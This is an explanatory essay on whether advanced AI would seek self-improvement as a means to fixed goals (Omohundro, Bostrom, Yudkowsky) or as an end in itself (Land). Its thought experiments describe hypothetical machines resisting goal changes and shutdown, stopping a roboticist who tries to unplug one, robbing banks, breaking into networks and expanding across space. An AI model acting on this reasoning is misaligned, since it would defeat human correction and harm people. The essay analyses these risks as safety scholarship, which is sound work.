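# Whether Intelligence Tends Toward Self-Amplification or Toward Instrumental Convergence

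## What the disagreement is about

Many people who write about advanced artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently capable system would try to make itself more capable. They disagree about what the extra capability would be for. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek it, along with survival and resources. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. The British philosopher Nick Land and other accelerationists think that the growth of intelligence begins as a means but becomes the goal that an advanced intelligence pursues for its own sake.

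An example used throughout the literature is a highly capable system that engineers build only to make paperclips. Before it has made many, it starts to rewrite its own software and buy more computers. The disagreement is about whether it does this for the sake of the paperclips and whether it will ever go back to making them. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that the system is still working toward paperclips, and that it will return to making them once further improvement would reduce the total number it makes. Land would expect the system to abandon the goal of making paperclips. The example uses a pointless goal deliberately, because if intelligence by itself corrected such goals, it should correct this one.

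### Intelligence, goals and expected utility

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system can be intelligent in this sense whatever its goals are, and it need not have good judgement about what is worth wanting. To illustrate this, Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner, and therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

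Yudkowsky argues in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article on Arbital, that a machine that can surround a star with solar collectors has the same power however we define intelligence. This is his answer to a possible objection, that nobody so foolish about ends deserves to be called intelligent.

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach something else. For most people, an evening with friends is a final goal. Filing a tax return, Bostrom's example, is an instrumental one, because people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. Wanting need not involve feeling here, so a machine wants paperclips if it reliably picks the actions that lead to more of them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, points out that he seems never to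 define a final goal in the book. It adds that the term assumes someone could build a machine whose final goals stay stable and override everything else, which is the assumption Land attacks.

Two technical terms make the idea of a goal precise. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the action:

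EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose someone leaving the house rates a walk without an umbrella at 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a walk with an umbrella at 8 in any weather. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so they take the umbrella. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected utility of going without rises to 9, so they leave it at home.

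For the paperclip machine, the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. Suppose it makes a million a day and has a hundred days to run. If it starts work immediately, it will make 100 million. It could instead spend the first ten days on a redesign that has a 50% chance of doubling its speed and otherwise changes nothing. The remaining ninety days would then yield either 180 million or 90 million, an expected 135 million. So the machine redesigns itself in order to make more paperclips. The two options tie when thirty days are left. After that, a redesign lowers the expected total, so the machine no longer chooses it.

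Without a deadline, even an agent with a limited goal may keep gathering resources indefinitely. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there really are 32 and gather more resources for further checks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has no other use for its time and resources, it has no reason to stop. Its final goal is still 32 paperclips. A machine's endless expansion therefore doesn't prove that it has given up its original goal, which makes the dispute with Land harder to settle by watching what machines do.

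### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues in his orthogonality thesis that a machine with such a goal could be brilliant. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that the thesis is about what is possible, and that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal might be very hard in practice.

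One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is really worth doing and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom answers it without relying on Hume. He argues that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh any moral discovery, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the relevant moral beliefs.

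Arguments of this kind establish rather little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they support the very weak claim that logic and physics rule out at most a few pairings of intelligence and motivation. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argued for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as impractical mathematical constructions and as physically possible machines.

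Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, and he defends the strong one. The weak form says that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get them. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble planning to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. A machine that wants paperclips without being paid faces the same planning problem and could be at least as good at it. The thesis does not cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form would be false if a paperclip machine had to lack some self-knowledge to avoid noticing that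 paperclips are pointless.

In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95 per cent as efficient a thinker as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equal to it in technology. He gave the thesis a 99 per cent chance of being true. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, thought that much too confident, though he would have called a version that required only 50 per cent efficiency "very likely". He listed several ways the thesis might fail, including the possibility that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their own influence have a fundamental advantage. Accelerationists believe something similar, though Christiano had no sympathy for their programme.

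The accelerationists can accept the weak form. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) defends Land's position and grants that a genius paperclip maximiser exists among all possible minds, but denies that such a goal would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. So the argument is mostly about which minds will come into existence and last.

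### What "intelligence amplifies itself" can mean

The idea that intelligence might increase itself goes back at least to 1965 and the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the passage in which Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

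Good's argument is about whether a machine could design a better machine, not whether it would choose to or for what purpose. People who say that intelligence tends to amplify itself do not always make clear which of these questions they are answering.

The claim that intelligence tends toward self-amplification may mean that many kinds of agents will want more intelligence as a means to other things. This is a form of instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky compares an agent that wants an intergalactic civilisation of beings leading good lives with one that wants to fill space with two-hundred-metre cheesecakes. Both need matter and energy, and both will do better if they are smarter. Bostrom qualifies the claim, since an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Land accepts the claim and builds his own case on Omohundro's 2008 list of convergent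 means, the "basic AI drives".

Or they may mean that each gain in ability will in fact make the next one easier to get. Yudkowsky deliberately separates this from motive by asking how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as it could, and leaving aside agents that would prefer not to. The answers he describes range from a "fizzle", in which returns dry up, through a "combustion", in which growth stays roughly exponential, as in the world economy, to an "explosion". By Yudkowsky's account, the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, holds something like the combustion view.

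Either side of the dispute about goals can accept any of these answers. A machine built to make paperclips could go through an intelligence explosion and still want paperclips, which is the outcome Yudkowsky fears. A machine could also value intelligence above everything else in a world where further gains were almost impossible to find. Evidence that AI systems speed up AI research is therefore evidence about feedback, and cannot by itself settle the dispute between Bostrom and Land.

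The two sides disagree about whether more intelligence will become the final goal. In a 2013 post, quoted by the blogger Malcolm Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land wrote that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argued that nature has never produced a final goal except through the overgrowth of an instrumental one. A miser, for example, at first wants money for what it buys but comes to want it for its own sake. Land expects the same to happen with intelligence, on a larger scale and with better reason, because intelligence improves every other means.

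This could happen in two ways, which call for different evidence. A machine that cares about paperclips might reflect on that goal and come to care about thinking instead. Or machines might never change their goals, but those that care about paperclips might lose out to others that cared about intelligence from the start. lumpenspace relies on both possibilities. Yudkowsky's standard reply is that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. That reply addresses the first possibility, but it doesn't show that such a machine would win a competition.

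A system could want more intelligence either as a means to another goal or as an end in itself, and the two kinds of system may behave almost identically until intelligence and the other goal conflict. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain. A machine that wanted intelligence only for the sake of making paperclips would likewise give up some of its intelligence whenever that produced more paperclips, while one that wanted intelligence for its own sake would refuse.

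### Land's politics, and a third position

Land's arguments come out of accelerationism, a political tendency. Benjamin Noys, a critic of it, coined the word for certain post-Marxist thinkers who hoped to break through the limits of capitalism by turning it against itself. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, names Land as the key figure in the revival of such ideas early this century. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, presents accelerationism as a problem of time pressure, in which events move too fast for anyone to form a view of them.

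By 2013 Land was also a leading voice of neoreaction, an anti-democratic right-wing movement that began with the American blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. In *Book Review*, a 2024 review of Land's collected blog posts, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor takes neoreaction as the starting point of Land's project. She describes neoreactionaries as united mainly by opposition to "the Cathedral", their name for the academic and media establishment. Land's own contribution to neoreaction includes an avowed Social Darwinism, and his writing about AI shows the same faith that selection is the source of everything valuable.

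Land was often answering other neoreactionaries, who wanted technology and markets to keep serving human purposes. Taylor thinks Land mostly encountered weak versions of orthogonality in those exchanges and did not refute Yudkowsky's version. One can accept much of Land's account of nature without sharing his enthusiasm for where it leads. Pollack, for example, finds it plausible that every final goal began as a useful means, but still sides with the human concerns that Land calls "monkey business".

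In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, written after the review, Taylor rejects orthogonality as a bad metaphor but does not adopt Land's position either. In Taylor's view, greater intelligence changes what an agent values, because an agent has to think to have coherent preferences about unfamiliar things. But agents that think equally well may still want different things.

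## Omohundro and Bostrom: self-improvement as one means among several

Steve Omohundro approached the question as an engineer. In 2007 he ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build software able to rewrite itself, because he thought people were bad at writing it. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he described programming errors that had blown up a rocket and killed hospital patients, and estimated that programmers on a large project produce about nine lines of working code a day. He wanted systems that could use a model of their own code and the machine running it to find and install improvements. No such system existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups working on one.

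Omohundro had also concluded that any sufficiently capable AI would try to improve itself, even if nobody designed it to, and that this made seemingly harmless goals dangerous. He made the case in several lectures and in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which became the standard reference.

### The chess robot

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as it can against good players. His argument does not depend on how engineers build it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, he calls any system intelligent if it tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms could all qualify.

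Such a robot's possible actions include changing its own program. Unlike a good move, which helps it in one game, a faster search algorithm helps it in every game it plays afterwards. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) weighs the one-time effort of discovering and installing an improvement against benefits that last for the rest of the robot's working life. The robot therefore gains most by improving early. In an essay on the Self-Aware Systems website, he suggests that the robot would study computer science and compiler design if it had access to its own source code.

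Designers might try to stop a chess robot from improving itself by locking its code away or giving it a revulsion at changing itself. Omohundro thought such efforts hopeless, because the robot could build a second machine to run the improved program, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve only that. His conclusion seems too strong, since a barrier that can be bypassed may still work if it makes an improvement take more resources than the extra chess is worth.

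Self-improvement is also risky for the robot. A mistake that changed its goal would spoil every later game, so Omohundro expects it to study its own workings carefully before changing them. If it could not tell how a redesign would affect its goal, it would have a reason not to make the change.

### Exploitable preferences

Omohundro expected systems that keep rewriting themselves to become more predictable. He thought that even systems with very different designs would grow more alike, because each would remove flaws that wasted its resources.

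Suppose someone would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. They would drive round the three cities indefinitely, using up time and fuel without ever being better off by their own standards. Omohundro calls this kind of flaw a vulnerability. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit. But selection only corrects mistakes that animals actually make, while a machine that can inspect itself can look for mistakes it has not made yet.

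Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and others later extended, to describe where this process ends. In his version, an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. The original proofs start from axioms about rational choice. Because a machine need not follow these axioms, Omohundro restated the proofs in terms of the losses it will suffer if it violates them.

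This is the weakest step in the argument. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. An agent that expects no such bookmaker, or simply never bets, may do better not to spend effort on becoming consistent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales identifies four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the theorem to apply, and finds that nobody has shown that breaking one of them, called continuity, guarantees a loss. An agent that breaks it might refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of some terrible outcome. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of that outcome, and also a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk. This may be odd, but the agent avoids a risk each time it pays.

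Bales also doubts that capable systems would avoid all the losses that other irregular preferences make possible. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are orderly, yet companies survive in ruthless markets. Circular preferences also raise a problem for self-improvement. Suppose an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A designs a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent considers worse. By Omohundro's own reasoning about goals, the original agent therefore has some reason not to build that successor.

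*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more sweeping objection that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else act against their own interests. Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the prospect of losses pushes systems somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. But even knowing that an agent maximises expected utility perfectly would not be enough to predict its behaviour, because one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. One would also need to know something about what the agent cares about.

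Omohundro's claim that all advanced systems converge on a single design is therefore doubtful. But the chess robot argument holds up fairly well against these objections, because we already know the robot's goal. Even without perfectly orderly preferences, the robot can predict that it will win no games once it is switched off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument for self-protection to roughly this point, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends.

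### Protecting the goal, the robot and its supplies

If someone tried to make the robot play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. A vague goal is also dangerous to the agent that has it. An agent that loves books but has never worked out exactly what it wants might end up burning them after a random change or a suggestion from an arsonist. So Omohundro expects a self-improving system to write out its utility function explicitly and guard it, for instance by keeping copies in safe places.

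Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because the machine physically stores its utility function. An agent might have a goal about the stored function itself. In his example, a system values the time during which its stored function equals zero, so it does best by setting the function to zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and reveal that desire to its enemies, because they would take its threats more seriously if they knew it wanted to carry them out. He credits the revenge case to Carl Shulman, who writes on risks from AI.

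Omohundro later added cases of bargaining under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system facing destruction might agree to new goals that kept some of the old ones. Bostrom's similar list includes an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trade with it, and one that already wants to become compassionate.

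In all these cases the agent changes its goal because the change serves its present goal. None of them involves the kind of change Nick Land expects, in which a chess robot thinks hard about chess and concludes that thinking is the better pursuit. This is hardly evidence against Land, though, because Omohundro assumes from the start that an agent judges every change by its current utility function, and Land rejects that assumption.

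The robot protects itself for the same reason that it protects its goal. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and its utility function, which counts only chess games, includes no penalty for murder. It might also spread copies of itself across several places so that losing one would matter less. The robot needs resources too. Omohundro names four that any physical or computational task uses: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). The robot has a reason to rob banks to pay for chess tutors, and to break into networks to run longer searches on other people's computers. It also has a reason to build a spaceship, since most matter and energy lie beyond Earth.

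Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, thought this picture too bleak for machines of middling strength. An AI that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it is less likely to win a conflict and also has less reason to start one, because it has to compare a risky fight with what it could get by cooperating. The same drives that could lead an overwhelmingly strong AI to steal could therefore lead a weak one to trade.

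### What Omohundro means by a drive

Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His lists of them vary. In the Singularity Summit talk they are efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Creativity covers the search for new ways to increase utility, and he thought it might even produce music and poetry. By 2013 he had dropped creativity and given self-improvement its own heading. On both lists, getting better at things is one of several useful activities, and it is useful because it serves the goal.

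Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine tries to resist by willpower. He observes that nobody has a drive to file tax returns, though most people have good reason to. Omohundro's own explanation is closer to Bostrom's view than the word suggests. He says a system can act against a drive, but this sets back its goal, so it will do so only if doing so also serves the goal enough to make up for the loss.

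So designers could counteract a drive by changing what the system values. In the Self-Aware Systems essay, Omohundro suggests that early systems should value shutting down gracefully in certain circumstances, put a low value on resources outside a fixed pool, and want human approval before they modify themselves. He has less faith in piecemeal prohibitions. A chess robot that had a strong aversion to being within ten feet of a cash machine might rob people from slightly farther away. If its designers taught it never to take things by force, it might hire somebody else to do so. Because the robot resists changes to its goals, designers would have to get its values right before it became capable.

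Omohundro claimed that an advanced AI with a simple goal would seek power unless its designers had given it reasons not to. An AI that shuts down when told to does not contradict this claim if its designers trained it to value obedience.

### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* restates Omohundro's central idea more cautiously. His instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals. The phrase "a wide range" is vague, and researchers have since tried to make it exact by proving theorems about power-seeking.

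Bostrom discusses five such instrumental goals: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He thinks keeping one's final goals is in a sense more basic than staying alive. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine may have little reason to preserve any particular body, as long as something with the same goals carries on. People find this strange because most of them value survival for its own sake.

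Better technology is useful to most agents, but developing it, learning to use it and fitting it in with what they already have take resources. Whether it is better also depends on the agent's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have been right that the looms were against their interests. Bostrom is more confident that a singleton, an agent with no serious rival, would have reason to seek advanced technology, because it could use it to arrange the world as it liked, though it might avoid technologies that could threaten its own stability.

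As an example of resource acquisition, Bostrom imagines self-reproducing space probes. Once an agent can build one, it can settle a large part of the observable universe by launching a single probe, so even slight benefits would justify the launch. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences, or computers to plan the best use of that planet. Impatience would not necessarily stop an agent either, because one that gives little weight to what it will gain in 100 million years gives equally little weight to the resources a probe will use then.

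The agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips belongs here too, but only because it loses nothing it cares about by checking again. If its designers gave it even a mild preference for leaving things alone, it would stop once another check was worth less to it than avoiding the disturbance. Competition is another limit, though Bostrom admits he does not fully understand its effects. An agent that arrives after others have claimed all the accessible resources may have nowhere to expand.

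### When more intelligence is not worth having

Bostrom argues that many agents would want cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, but he qualifies this claim heavily. In standard models of decision-making, the value of new information is the difference between the results an agent can expect from its best choices with the information and without it. This value is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it has learned, but it is zero if the information would never change a decision. For example, a chess robot has no use for the history of Portugal unless knowing it helps the robot win games.

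The models also leave out the resources that learning and thinking use. Intelligence takes time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing power to maintain. When these demands outweigh the benefits, an agent will prefer to know less and be less intelligent. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests its own brain.

Bostrom's point about reliable advisers matters for artificial systems, which might use fewer resources by consulting a cleverer program than by becoming one. An agent might also value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, or because it helps in dealing with others. For example, someone who does not know a secret cannot be threatened into revealing it.

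Bostrom expects a rational agent to put a very high value on improving its intelligence in one situation. This is when the agent has goals that it can always satisfy further, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. If it gets there first, it may be able to decide what happens to all life that began on Earth and to every resource within reach.

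Bostrom makes that prediction for "at least" this special case, and the prediction depends on both conditions. An agent with a goal it could easily complete would have little to gain from controlling the galaxy, and an agent surrounded by equals could not expect to gain that control by becoming slightly more intelligent.

### Dividing time between improvement and production

The costs and benefits are easiest to see when time is the only cost. Suppose an agent has H days and makes 10 units of something a day. If it spends the first t days improving itself, it multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.05t and has H − t days left for production:

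Total = 10 × (1 + 0.05t) × (H − t)

The total is highest when t = (H − 20)/2, or when t = 0 if H is 20 or less. An agent with 100 days should improve itself for 40. It then makes 30 units a day for the remaining 60 days, for a total of 1,800, compared with 1,000 if it had started production immediately. An agent with 20 days should not improve itself, since even one day of improvement would reduce its total from 200 units to 199.5.

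After 40 of the 100 days, improvement and production are about equally valuable. One more day of improvement would add half a unit a day over the remaining 60 days, or about 30 units, but would mean losing a day's production, also 30 units. This is an instance of what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, which holds that a system does best when a little more of any resource would be equally valuable wherever it was used. He applies the principle to memory and processors, and to the sizes of the heart and lungs. In the Stanford talk, he uses similar reasoning to answer the worry that a machine able to think about its own thinking might never do anything else. At some point, he argues, acting has a higher expected utility than further thought.

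An agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would have no reason to stop improving itself after 40 days. It would continue for all 100 and finish able to produce units at six times its original rate, without having made any. It might make some units, but only to exchange them for better hardware.

The two agents behaved identically for the first 40 days, and that period would be longer if improvements compounded. Suppose each day of improvement raised the agent's current rate by 5 per cent. An agent that cared only about production would then improve itself for about 80 of its 100 days and make roughly 9,900 units in the last 20. With 1,000 days, it would spend about 980 on improvement and produce nothing in the first two years.

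## Yudkowsky: runaway self-improvement in the service of a fixed goal

Since at least 2001, Yudkowsky has expected AI systems to improve themselves quickly and by a great deal. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought that machines might soon far surpass humans because they could redesign themselves, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out safety measures that relied on a machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since they would fail in the long run. He and Hanson disagreed about how fast such improvement would go.

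Yudkowsky expects a machine that goes through this process to become vastly more intelligent as a means to whatever it already wanted. He does not think it will come to value the process itself. He defended this view on Arbital and returned to it with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement.

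### Why a paperclip machine need not be defective

Yudkowsky's argument from the aliens who pay for paperclips relies on questions about planning being factual. The questions of how many paperclips a plan would produce, and how to find a plan that produces a lot of them, have the same answers whether someone wants the paperclips or the money. He also writes on Arbital that it would count against strong orthogonality if it were especially hard for a machine to ensure that it kept pursuing paperclips, or to design a successor that would pursue them.

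Yudkowsky argues that a machine that cares only about paperclips could be a good scientist without being curious. Anyone who can see why studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips has found a better plan for making them, and a sufficiently capable machine would find and follow the same plan. In this case instrumental convergence supports orthogonality, since a machine can get the benefits of curiosity without valuing knowledge for its own sake. This assumes that the machine is good at judging which research will be useful, and a less capable machine might do better with curiosity.

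Yudkowsky also points to mathematical descriptions of ideal agents, which work with any utility function. The simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves. By early 2017 researchers had described agents that could reason about their own design and keep their goals, but the computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n took 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 5 would take about four billion steps, and one of size 10 would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects orthogonality must explain why researchers could make such designs efficient for kind goals but not for making paperclips.

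That is a fair challenge to people who think all machines will become kind, but less of one to Christiano, who suspected that only some goals might be stable in powerful systems that can reflect on themselves. Perhaps a machine that retrains parts of itself can check only goals that refer directly to its sensory data. Human-friendly goals might then be among the unstable ones, so a failure of orthogonality could make AI more dangerous.

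### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows what it does and expects that he would commit murders if he took it. He judges this outcome by his current values, and he does not want anyone to be murdered, so he refuses the pill.

Yudkowsky's paperclip machine refuses to change its goal for the same reason. *Preference stability*, a LessWrong page that repeats the example, adds that the machine will refuse such changes "by default". This allows for the exceptions Omohundro and Bostrom described, such as an agent that changes its goal as part of a bargain.

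Yudkowsky argues that this reasoning does not protect beliefs in the way it protects goals. Someone who thinks the sky is green could refuse a pill that would make them think it is blue, because they would then believe something they now consider false. But they still have good reason to look at the sky and revise their belief to match what they see. A paperclip machine has no similar reason to let its goal of making paperclips depend on what it observes, since that would not lead to more paperclips.

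In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use an old joke to show which preferences the argument covers. A man is glad that he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear spinach. His only objection to eating spinach is that he dislikes it, so a pill that made him enjoy it would do him no harm. Murder is different because the victims would still be dead however much the murderer enjoyed killing them. The argument therefore applies to agents that care about what happens in the world, while a machine that cared only about feeling satisfied might willingly change its tastes.

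Even a machine whose goal is about the world may risk losing that goal. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine chooses new code by the number of paperclips it expects to result. Suppose a redesign would double its output but has a 10 per cent chance of permanently removing its goal, so that it makes no paperclips. Its expected output is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times what it was, so it goes ahead. After ten such redesigns, its expected output is about 357 times the original, but there is a 65 per cent chance that it has lost its goal. A careful machine would look for a safer redesign first, but if it found none, it would take the risk because that maximises expected paperclips. Land's reply to Yudkowsky describes a similar gamble, a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee.

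### Why the machine would not find its goal silly

In *Orthogonality*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. This person may find the cubes boring, but won't give them up for something more interesting unless it would also feed the family. A machine that always does whatever leads to the most cubes wouldn't give them up either, though many people feel that a brilliant machine would eventually notice that its goal was pointless. The machine could get full marks in an ethics exam, and would probably be better than any human at working out which action was most moral, but it wouldn't choose its actions on that basis.

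Yudkowsky and Soares expect an intelligent machine to correct many of its faults. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* compares an AI that makes overconfident predictions about biology experiments with one that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. The first AI has a reason to change, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. When the second examines its goal, it finds no such reason, because wanting giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. If someone asked why it stayed trapped in such a silly preference, it could ask why they stayed trapped in loving their family. It probably wouldn't get bored, because boredom is a particular human feeling that it has no reason to share.

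This contradicts the view that anyone who really understands what is right must be moved to do it. A defender could say that the cube machine does not really understand morality, even if it can predict every moral judgement people make. Yudkowsky thinks this reply only changes how we use the word "understand", and that the machine would go on making cubes. He does not conclude that morality is arbitrary. Such a machine can teach us how to make cubes, but not whether anyone ought to make them, because it never considers that question.

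Yudkowsky's reply works well against the claim that intelligence alone must correct a silly goal. It is weaker as a forecast, because it starts with a machine that already does whatever leads to the most cubes. Engineers might never build such a machine. The goal might also lose its clear meaning if the machine's basic concepts changed, which is one of Taylor's main concerns.

### Why such a future would hold little of value

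In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by minds that have inherited human morality in detail, along with the standards by which people judge and revise it. He imagines a critic who calls this provincial, since a galaxy of creatures quite unlike us might find great value in their own pursuits.

Yudkowsky has no objection to strange creatures. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, answers the same charge of prejudice against them. Its author would be thrilled if people could build AIs that cared about sentient beings everywhere, however alien, but doesn't think anyone is on track to do so. Wanting other beings to flourish is itself a value that a machine may lack.

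In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the main reason to expect any feature of life to exist in the distant future is that something will want it there. They fear a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines collect the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it. Happiness might survive without anyone wanting it if it made thinking more efficient, but they doubt it does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played well by estimating its chances of winning, and they see no reason why feeling pleasure and pain would have made it play better.

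They are much less certain about this than about the danger to humanity. They think a superintelligence has well under a 50 per cent chance of caring about consciousness and a still lower chance of caring about happy experiences, though they say neither would shock them. Even a machine that valued pleasure might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that could feel it, which they would consider a tragedy. They want a future in which people care about one another and lead full and varied lives, and by that standard a galaxy of ever more intelligent machines could be worthless.

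In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the usual theoretical arguments for this fragility also apply to people. If pursuing slightly wrong values to the extreme leads to a worthless world, then two people with slightly different values should each fear a future that the other controls. Carlsmith acknowledges the obvious reply that AIs may differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another. Yudkowsky says the 2025 book places little emphasis on the old fragility argument because he thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI whose values are almost right.

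### Goals that nobody chose

The paperclip machine has the goal its engineers chose, but in the 2025 argument engineers cannot choose an AI's goals. The book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods. Companies make AI systems by adjusting huge numbers of internal weights until the systems perform well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them caring about other things. Most people would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AIs with a similar tangle of drives that nobody intended but that produced good results in training.

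In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would probably improve itself once it could, and might learn to edit its own weights or design a successor that was easier to understand. But it would correct only what it considered flaws. They observe that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is likely to become more dangerous. Drug addiction shows that people can change themselves, by mistake or by choice, in ways they then don't want to reverse.

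Reflection can also settle conflicts between an AI's drives, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the result could depend on small accidents. They know several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought on one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. An AI's early reflections might be just as decisive. After enough changes, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which its main preferences hardly change.

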